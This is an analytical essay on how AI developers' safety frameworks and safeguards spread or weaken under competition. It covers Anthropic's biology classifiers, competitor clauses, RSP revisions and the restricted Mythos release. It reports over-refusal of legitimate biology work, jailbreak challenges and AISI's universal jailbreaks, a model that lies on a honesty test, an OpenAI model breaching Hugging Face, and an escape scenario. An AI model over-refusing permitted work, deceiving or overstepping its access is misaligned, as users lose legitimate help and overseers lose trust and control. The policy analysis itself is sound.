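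Each company published a report after people complained that it was missing, so concern for reputation may have had some effect. But a report published weeks after the release can't help anybody decide whether the release was safe. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still advising xAI to connect its thresholds to its release decisions.

### Responsible Care

None of these studies shows whether a company with a framework is safer than the same company would be without one. Researchers could get closer to an answer for Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary code, because they had a measure of conduct that the companies had not chosen. Since 1987, US law has required many factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public federal inventory.

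King and Lenox used this inventory's data from 1987 to 1996 and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared them with the releases expected from a plant of its size and type.

Members might have been on a worse path before they joined. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, addresses this with statistical methods meant to separate the effect of joining from differences between companies that join and those that don't. Using data from 1988 to 2001, it estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, a worse result than King and Lenox's.

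In a companion study of accidents, however, the same two economists estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds. The results may differ because an explosion kills a company's own workers and shuts its own plant, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, a voluntary code without penalties can work where it helps companies do something already in their interest.

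The pollution results suggest that scoring companies on their documents can be misleading. Members of Responsible Care had signed detailed codes of practice, so grading chemical companies on their written commitments would probably have put members ahead of non-members, but the inventory data suggested the opposite. SaferAI's scores and the White House study both rely on what companies publish, and neither has an independent measure of conduct to check it against.

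The accident results are somewhat more encouraging for AI. A developer whose model escaped its control and caused a disaster would probably suffer badly itself, as a chemical company does after an explosion. The developer would suffer less if a criminal used its model and nobody traced the help back to the company. The programme's early members also faced no penalties, unlike large developers under California's law.

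King and Lenox's method can't simply be repeated for AI. They studied about 1,500 companies, while only twelve AI companies have published frameworks under the Seoul commitments. A comparable study would also need a figure that every developer had to report in the same form, such as how often outside testers get past its safeguards.

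## Safeguards against biological weapons misuse, 2025–2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3, the stricter safeguards it had promised in 2023 against misuse such as making biological weapons. Publishing a framework had been a small burden, but these safeguards used extra computing power whenever customers used the model and blocked some legitimate requests. By the end of August, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had described biological safeguards of their own.

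### What Anthropic switched on

The main new safeguard for Claude Opus 4 was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' requests and Claude's responses and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company first described prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them.

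Anthropic expected that a person without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. Its classifiers therefore target universal jailbreaks rather than trying to block every dangerous fact. A universal jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's defences on nearly any question in a subject.

Some jailbreaks will still work, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company planned to catch them. Slower but more accurate monitors check conversations afterwards, and contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 to people who report a universal jailbreak. It also vets some organisations by hand and exempts them from the classifiers if their work requires it.

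ASL-3 also covers theft of a model's weights, since a thief could use them to run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. A less common control limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. In a hypothetical case with one terabyte of weights and a limit of 10 megabits per second, copying them would take more than nine days, which would give security staff time to notice.

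### What the safeguards cost

The published figures on refusals and computing power come from research versions of the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The improved system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of ordinary requests and needed a fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' baseline design. For the version it switched on in May 2025, Anthropic said only that the increase in computing power was "moderate".

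These averages understate how much the classifiers affect specialists. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test of much harder questions written by experts. A working chemist might therefore find the classifiers a serious nuisance, even though most customers would rarely notice them. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so a company can reduce wrongful refusals by spending more on computing.

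Anthropic kept the safeguards narrow so that Claude would not become less helpful than its rivals, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. In February 2026 the company wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 alone and at "reasonable costs", but that it might not be able to do the same for higher levels.

### Why Anthropic acted without proof

Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these safeguards. In a trial described in the model's system card, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. This is a large improvement in planning, but it doesn't show that anyone could have carried out the plans.

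Under the RSP, Anthropic had to apply the higher standard unless it could show that a model was well below the threshold, and it could no longer show that. It also wanted practice with the safeguards before it definitely needed them. It reserved the right to remove them if later tests were reassuring.

The level of risk was still uncertain in February 2026. Anthropic's models by then passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic admitted that this gave it a weak case for asking other companies to act. Its ASL-3 safeguards showed competitors that it was worried, but they were not evidence that the worry was justified.

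### What competitors did

On 18 June 2025, four weeks after the release of Opus 4, OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology, the level at which they could give meaningful help to novices with basic training. OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it would withhold step-by-step laboratory instructions from the general public, block suspicious answers automatically and have people review some cases. It considered it unacceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before acting.

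On 17 July OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and run programs, as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the classification as a precaution taken without "definitive evidence" that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. One employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the product without safeguards against such harm. In August OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification, also as a precaution.

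Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released on 1 August 2025, put the model at the company's early-warning level because the model had enough knowledge to help with some stages of some attacks. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 late, on 20 August. The card described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons and reported that Grok 4 had outperformed human experts on biology tests.

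Filters of this kind work only if the company runs the model itself, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters. Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Before OpenAI released open-weight models that August, it filtered some hazardous material out of the training data, then tested a copy trained to be as capable as possible in biology. The copy stayed below OpenAI's High capability threshold, so OpenAI published the weights. DeepSeek and the other Chinese open-weight developers do not appear to have published a comparable test.

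### Whether OpenAI followed Anthropic

OpenAI was already moving toward stronger biological safeguards. In February 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic warned within days of each other that their next models might be able to help novices make biological weapons. In April, a month before Opus 4, OpenAI published a revised framework that kept its rule against deploying models rated High before reducing their risks. It also released o3 that month with early versions of its biological safeguards, although it rated the model below High. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected some of o3's successors to reach the High threshold.

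The best evidence that Anthropic had some influence comes from OpenAI's test results. AI Lab Watch pointed out in *ChatGPT Agent* that the product scored about the same as o3 on tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so the scores alone don't explain why it rated ChatGPT Agent High. Eight weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown that a company could apply its stricter safeguards without first proving that it needed them. OpenAI then did the same and gave a very similar explanation.

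But a product that can act on the web may be more dangerous than its test scores suggest. OpenAI had forecast the change in June and already had most of the safeguards. It would probably have introduced them in 2025 without Anthropic's example, though the example may have made it easier for OpenAI to act on uncertain evidence.

Anthropic may have had more influence through its research, because it published its classifier method in January 2025, before any of these releases. In February 2026 it listed as one of the RSP's successes that "some companies" had adopted similar classifiers, but it did not name them. The companies may also have learned from the same people. Anthropic worked out how an attacker might use its models partly at a workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI and Google helped found.

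*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's High classification a "significant step".

### How strong the safeguards are

Anthropic ran a public challenge on an earlier version of its classifiers, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours, averaging about 50. Anthropic warned that the deployed version might be easier to beat because it used smaller classifiers and aimed to refuse fewer legitimate requests.

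The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models from several companies, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. This is evidence that some safeguards improved, but the institute did not name the models, so it does not show which company led.

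Outsiders know less about security. AI Lab Watch noted in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own High standard for protecting model weights. AI Lab Watch also considered the standard too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that OpenAI met it.

*BioFirewall* (2026) offers a rare comparison of how often models refuse. Its researchers asked models to judge whether genetic sequences were hazardous, and counted how often they declined to try:

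| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

In a smaller set of calls, Sonnet 5 refused 94 of 200 and DeepSeek-v4-flash refused none of 141. The task was itself a safety check, so the refusals obstructed biosecurity work. The results suggest that a biologist who wants fewer refusals can get them by switching to another company's model, and that wrongful refusals vary widely even among Anthropic's own models. They don't measure how well the safeguards resist an attacker.

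### Biologists as customers

The conflict with customers became much sharper in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The company promoted it for drug discovery, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, but rerouted almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model. By then Anthropic was less tentative about the danger. It wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift".

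Anthropic also explained that refining the classifiers first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The broad block therefore let it sell Fable 5 to everyone else sooner but left biologists worse off.

Users reported that the safeguards had blocked harmless requests and interrupted some sessions mid-task. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that the blocking had become a running joke. An anonymous biologist complained in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that the safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and that outsiders could not inspect the tests Anthropic used to justify them.

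The biologist also reported careless errors in a biology benchmark that Anthropic had released, including a question about a "human organ" that used mouse gene data. That benchmark measures ordinary data analysis, so its errors are only indirect evidence about the weapons tests. Publishing the weapons tests in full might help attackers, but researchers who lose access have to take Anthropic's word for the reason.

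Anthropic reported blocking researchers who had hidden their location and the purpose of possible bioweapon research (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*).

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifiers, which cut rerouted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. Most everyday health and educational questions were no longer rerouted, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still were, so the model remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

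Both companies offer vetted biologists exceptions to their general rules. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was working on access for vetted institutions. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and, R&D World reported, first opened it by invitation to selected US organisations. Anthropic lists its more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as available to vetted organisations. It has also said that projects in its rare disease grant programme may receive exemptions.

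Amodei said in October 2026 that competitors compete with Anthropic by advertising more permissive biology features. This is plausible, since a drug company that keeps getting refusals has a reason to switch, but there is little public evidence of such advertising. OpenAI describes its approach as "conservative". In its biodefence plan, OpenAI proposes equipping "responsible defenders" with advanced capabilities, which is closer to a sales pitch, but it also promises safeguards and does not offer the general public fewer refusals. Salespeople may still make the comparison in private.

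Anthropic provides the clearest example of such advertising, describing the safeguards in its verification programme as "more permissive for biology-related work". Companies now have a commercial reason to compete over how quickly they approve legitimate biologists and how rarely they refuse them by mistake. That competition could improve safety if it leads to more accurate classifiers and better vetting, but it becomes a race to the bottom if companies win customers by letting dangerous requests through. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening, because customers see fewer refusals in both cases.

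The basic safeguards spread among the companies that run their own leading models: automatic screening for weapons requests, and a willingness to act before the danger was certain. OpenAI also adopted vetted access. Anthropic's near-total block on biology did not spread, and Anthropic relaxed it within about two months. The company attributed the change to better classifiers, though customer complaints were also a reason to relax the block.

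### The five tests applied

1. Who moved first? Anthropic did in publishing a classifier method and in releasing a model under its stricter standard. OpenAI had early biological safeguards on o3 before Opus 4 came out.

2. Does the content, or the competitor's stated reasons, point to the leader? The methods and the precautionary argument are similar, but OpenAI's June announcement does not mention Anthropic. It cites the company's own framework and forecasts.

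3. What other causes were at work? Several companies' models became much better at biology within the same few months, which could have alarmed each company separately. This is the strongest alternative explanation.

4. What did the practice cost? The cost was moderate for most products and high for customers in biology. Competitors accepted the moderate cost, which is better evidence of real commitment than a published framework. None is known to have accepted the cost of blocking nearly all biology.

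5. Did the company carry it out? Customers run into the refusals and outside testers can attack the classifiers, so this practice is easier to check than most. The security of the weights is not.

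## Commitments to pause, and clauses that depend on competitors

Biological safeguards made Anthropic's models somewhat more expensive to run. A commitment not to train or release a model until adequate safeguards are in place could cost a company far more, because its competitors might keep training and releasing theirs during the pause. Anthropic made such a commitment in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. If a careful developer's example can lead its competitors to do more about safety, dropping a commitment might lead them to do less.

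Some frameworks also contain competitor clauses, which make a company's safeguards depend on what its competitors do. Under such a clause, weak safeguards at one company can justify weaker safeguards at another.

### How the clauses developed

Anthropic's first RSP had only the narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as one caused by "a clearly bad actor".

A week later METR published a much broader template clause, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The clause would let a developer keep scaling if it thought the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

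Anthropic moved towards METR's version in October 2024. According to Williams and Freund, the new clause applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. In principle, the clause made all of Anthropic's safeguards conditional, but it was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding.

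In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would have to wait for an actual release, unlike Anthropic, which could act on a forecast. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's. The clause still drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark (Fortune, 2025).

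OpenAI's clause resembles the one Anthropic published six months earlier. But it also resembles METR's text, and a company worried about falling behind its competitors could easily have thought of it independently.

### How two clauses can lower both companies' safeguards

Suppose companies A and B have safeguards that experts would score at 8 and 7 out of 10. Each has a clause that lets it lower its safeguards when the other's are weaker. The table compares two versions of this clause. The first has no limit, and each company goes one point below its competitor to win back customers. The second requires a company to stay half a point above its competitor.

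| | No limit | Must stay above the competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A 8, B 7 | A 8, B 7 |
| A reacts to B | A 6, B 7 | A 7.5, B 7 |
| B reacts to A | A 6, B 5 | No change, because A's safeguards are stronger |
| A reacts to B | A 4, B 5 | No change |

If there is no limit, both companies reach zero after a few more rounds. Neither breaks its policy at any step, and each can truthfully blame the other.

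OpenAI's promise to remain more protective works like the right-hand column and stops the spiral, but it still lets the least careful company set the level. If B fell to 3 for reasons of its own, A could then drop to 3.5.

The condition about overall risk should prevent a fall that large, but it gets easier to meet as B's safeguards get weaker. Once anyone can get dangerous help from B's model, A can argue that weakening its own safeguards adds little risk. Confirming that the landscape has changed helps keep A from lowering its safeguards because of a rumour about B. OpenAI would judge all of this itself. Outsiders could check only whether it had acknowledged the change, and they might not know that a change had occurred.

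### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) leaves that commitment out. Anthropic explained that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

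The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For weapons that people with basic technical training could make, the two are close, and Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. They differ much more for AI that could automate research, where Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, logs of all its critical development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require a security standard that Anthropic says it can't promise to meet alone.

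Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's starting point for future models has changed from strong safeguards to weaker ones. Under the old policy, it could lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it will raise them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

Appendix A sets out when Anthropic's safeguards depend on its competitors. The first two rows of this table apply only to "highly capable" models, which could dramatically accelerate research. The appendix has no terms for the situation in the last row.

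| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
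| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last situation is arguably the most likely. A Bloomberg report in The Star, *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, said that under the change Anthropic would no longer delay dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead. That is accurate unless every close competitor has demonstrably strong safeguards. A single secretive competitor could release Anthropic from its promise to match the others, because Anthropic would lack strong evidence about that competitor's safeguards.

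The promise to match a better safeguard is a competitor clause that can raise a developer's safeguards. If B in the example raised its safeguards from 7 to 9 at a reasonable cost, A would have to try to follow. Williams and Freund welcomed this as support for a race to the top and encouraged other companies to copy it. But the promise requires only an effort to match, while Anthropic's old promise would have stopped a release.

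Anthropic kept part of METR's demand for candour. If it decides that the industry's models pose a high risk but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the decision.

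### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was still the current version when the company updated its policy page on 2 December. The terms in Appendix A are the same except for an addition from April, in which Anthropic says that the appendix doesn't prevent it from pausing in other situations and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Outsiders could hardly ever show that Anthropic had broken this statement of intent.

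Other revisions changed the thresholds. In May Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model used to reach it by significantly helping, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support. Now the model has to replace expertise that perhaps only hundreds of people have. But the potential harm only has to be comparable to COVID-19, where before it had to be far worse.

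The threshold for automated research matters more here, because it determines which models count as "highly capable". In version 3.0 a model reached it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. Version 3.4 has two routes. Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI progress could double in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, with further acceleration likely. The policy gives an example of doubling:

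```
normal year:    3x compute × 3x algorithmic efficiency = 9x
doubled pace:   9x × 9x                                = 81x
```

In July Anthropic also decided that the second route would not apply if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a constant pace might stay constant. The decision also makes the threshold harder to reach, so the promises that depend on it take effect later.

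Anthropic nonetheless concluded that it had reached the threshold. In its share filing of 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, that model had probably not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already reached it.

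Appendix A may therefore apply soon, if it doesn't already. Anthropic would probably struggle to find clear evidence that neither OpenAI nor Google will soon have a similar model, so its promise to delay when it leads may never take effect. Even so, the company paused the general release of new advanced models that month, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

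### Whether Anthropic should have kept the promise

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the rewrite. He argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He writes that some companies not far behind the leaders, which he doesn't name, would treat a pause by one developer as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

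A pause might still be worthwhile if it persuaded governments to act. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because a company can spend a long time unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. A company that paused during this period would seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that pausing as a warning might one day be Anthropic's best option, but he doesn't want the company to commit to it in advance.

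His other main argument is that the old promise distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have needed safeguards strong enough to stop state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build these within about two years except by pausing, possibly for years, or by slowing down almost as much. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. His account is more credible than most of what companies report about themselves because he is an insider making an admission against his employer's interest, but it also supports the change he wanted.

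Anthropic gave similar reasons and added that the political climate had turned against regulation. It said it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. Anthropic has also opposed pausing outside the RSP. In November 2026, Amodei called for slower development but still described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable".

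Williams and Freund, analysts at the research organisation GovAI, first reacted negatively to Anthropic's new policy. They thought the old promise to pause made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that a pause would have been a credible warning. In their view, a report in which the company admits to high risk but justifies a release anyway would not have the same effect. They became more positive after studying the policy, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and partly because the policy newly requires it to publish risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't follow.

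They also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They argued that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it had. And they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return.

Karnofsky had considered the danger of starting a race to the bottom. He wrote that waiting until the promise was about to bind would have sent a much worse signal, by teaching competitors that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He hoped other companies would adopt policies like the new one. He did not expect any frontier developer to pause alone for long because of such a policy, so he saw little harm in developers admitting this.

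Critics had made almost the same prediction. In 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard these policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, quotes this argument in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and concludes that Anthropic's old policy failed because its requirements applied to Anthropic alone.

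Gallagher's other examples involve companies departing from their promises without using a competitor clause:

- OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026 but did not clearly meet its own standard for safeguards against misalignment. It said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.
- xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
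- Google released an updated Deep Think in February 2026 and said that existing evaluations of an older model covered it. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said it had also run additional safety evaluations.

OpenAI disputes this reading of its framework, and the xAI case is much clearer than the other two. Even so, the examples suggest that a company can lower its safeguards by reinterpreting its own rules, without citing a competitor.

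Karnofsky and the critics mostly agree that a voluntary policy would not have made a developer pause for long, but they disagree about what to do next. Karnofsky would replace the promise with ambitious but achievable goals. Gallagher wants independent experts to write the standards and a government regulator to oversee them. Williams and Freund suggest that a promise can do some good even if the company would probably break it, because breaking it would hurt the company. Anthropic's case doesn't show how much, since it changed the policy before the promise took effect. The change drew bad publicity but faced no obvious legal obstacle, because Anthropic complies with California's law through a separate framework.

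### What competitors changed afterwards

The report by Williams and Freund appeared within weeks of version 3.0, so competitors have had about nine months to do what the two feared. Four companies, including Anthropic, have softened their promises to pause since December 2025. This broadly fits the fear, but the order of events doesn't show that any of the other three needed Anthropic's excuse to soften theirs.

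Some other developers had weakened their frameworks before Anthropic weakened its own in February 2026, so Anthropic was joining a trend as much as leading one. OpenAI added its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0. xAI replaced firm promises with statements of what it "may" do in August 2025, and Google DeepMind did the same the following month.

OpenAI's changes since then have other plausible causes. On 28 May OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. It serves as OpenAI's official framework under California law and as its public summary under the EU Code of Practice, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for OpenAI's wider practices. Anthropic had already split its documents this way. OpenAI may have copied the idea, but both companies had to satisfy the same laws,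 and a separate legal document is an obvious way to do so.

A company that keeps its most ambitious promises out of its legal document can drop them later with less risk of a fine. This could make the promises easier to weaken, but it might also make them easier to publish. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law.

In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a forthcoming system, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also made several changes to its safety practices. Its original framework barred further development of a model whose risk remained critical after safeguards, so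 the rewrite began about when its strictest rules might have started to restrict it. The critics expect companies to retreat at that point, but a responsible company would also discover then that its rules needed improving, and would have reason to tighten them after a breach.

Competitors' revisions have not all gone in the same direction. Meta's 2026 revision added commitments. Anthropic's revision both weakened and strengthened its commitments, dropping a promise to pause but adding a requirement to publish more.

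### The five tests applied

1. Who moved first? Anthropic published a competitor clause before OpenAI did, and METR had proposed a broad one before either. On weakening a framework, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all moved before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

2. Does the content, or the competitor's stated reasons, point to the leader? OpenAI's 2025 clause is similar to Anthropic's of 2024, though with more conditions. The reported background to its 2026 rewrite is its own models' abilities and a security breach, which points away from Anthropic.

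3. What other causes were at work? Several companies' models were approaching thresholds that would have triggered expensive safeguards, and new laws gave them a reason to reorganise their documents. Either could have produced these revisions without Anthropic's example.

4. What did the practice cost? Weakening a promise saves money and costs mainly reputation. A company needs little encouragement to do it, so a retreat that follows Anthropic's is weaker evidence of influence than the adoption of an expensive safeguard would be. Anthropic's example may still have reduced the cost to reputation, since a competitor can now say that even Anthropic dropped its promise.

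5. Did the company carry it out? Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but kept its existing ASL-3 protections. Its promise to match a competitor's better safeguards is harder to assess, because Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough and the cost comparable.

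## Restricted release of models with strong hacking ability, 2026

In February 2026, the month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic already had models that it would soon consider too good at hacking for public release. On 7 April it gave one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations only. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. Anthropic's written policy did not require this delay. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #162* that cybersecurity is not a major category in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, though it is in the equivalent policies of OpenAI and Google.

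### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic gave its reasons in *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme it set up for the restricted release. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted the organisations that maintain important software to fix its flaws first.

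Anthropic also did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous answers. It planned to try new ones on a less capable model, where a failure would do less harm.

Anthropic's eleven launch partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Several of the partners develop AI models themselves, so Anthropic gave some of its competitors a model that it kept from the public.

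IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies", which omits the 40 or so other participants but fairly describes who came first. A good argument for starting with large organisations is that when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. But small companies with their own software to protect had to manage without the model.

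### What the delay cost

Anthropic says it committed up to $100 million in usage credits, valued at its own prices, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It charged $125 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model generated, so $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens, which presumably cost Anthropic less than $100 million to produce. Even the full $100 million is only about 1% of the company's estimated expenses in 2025.

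Anthropic may have lost more in sales. The public waited nine weeks after the April announcement and about four months after February, though only Anthropic knows exactly what it had in February. But Anthropic might not have been able to sell the model widely that spring anyway. In a draft announcement that leaked in March, it described Mythos as very expensive to run and said it was working to make the model much more efficient before any general release. Mowshowitz thought the expense was plausibly one reason for the delay. At about the same time, Anthropic tightened its peak-hour usage limits to manage demand for its existing models. If it was short of computing power, it lost fewer sales by holding Mythos back than the length of the delay suggests.

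### Whether the danger was real

Sam Altman called the restriction "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Anthropic was in fact giving away $100 million in credits, though free credits are also a good way to win large customers. Altman also said that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group.

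According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), however, had early access and could evaluate it.

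AISI's results at first seemed to support the sceptics. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, although the network had no active defences. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available. He also cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from the user.

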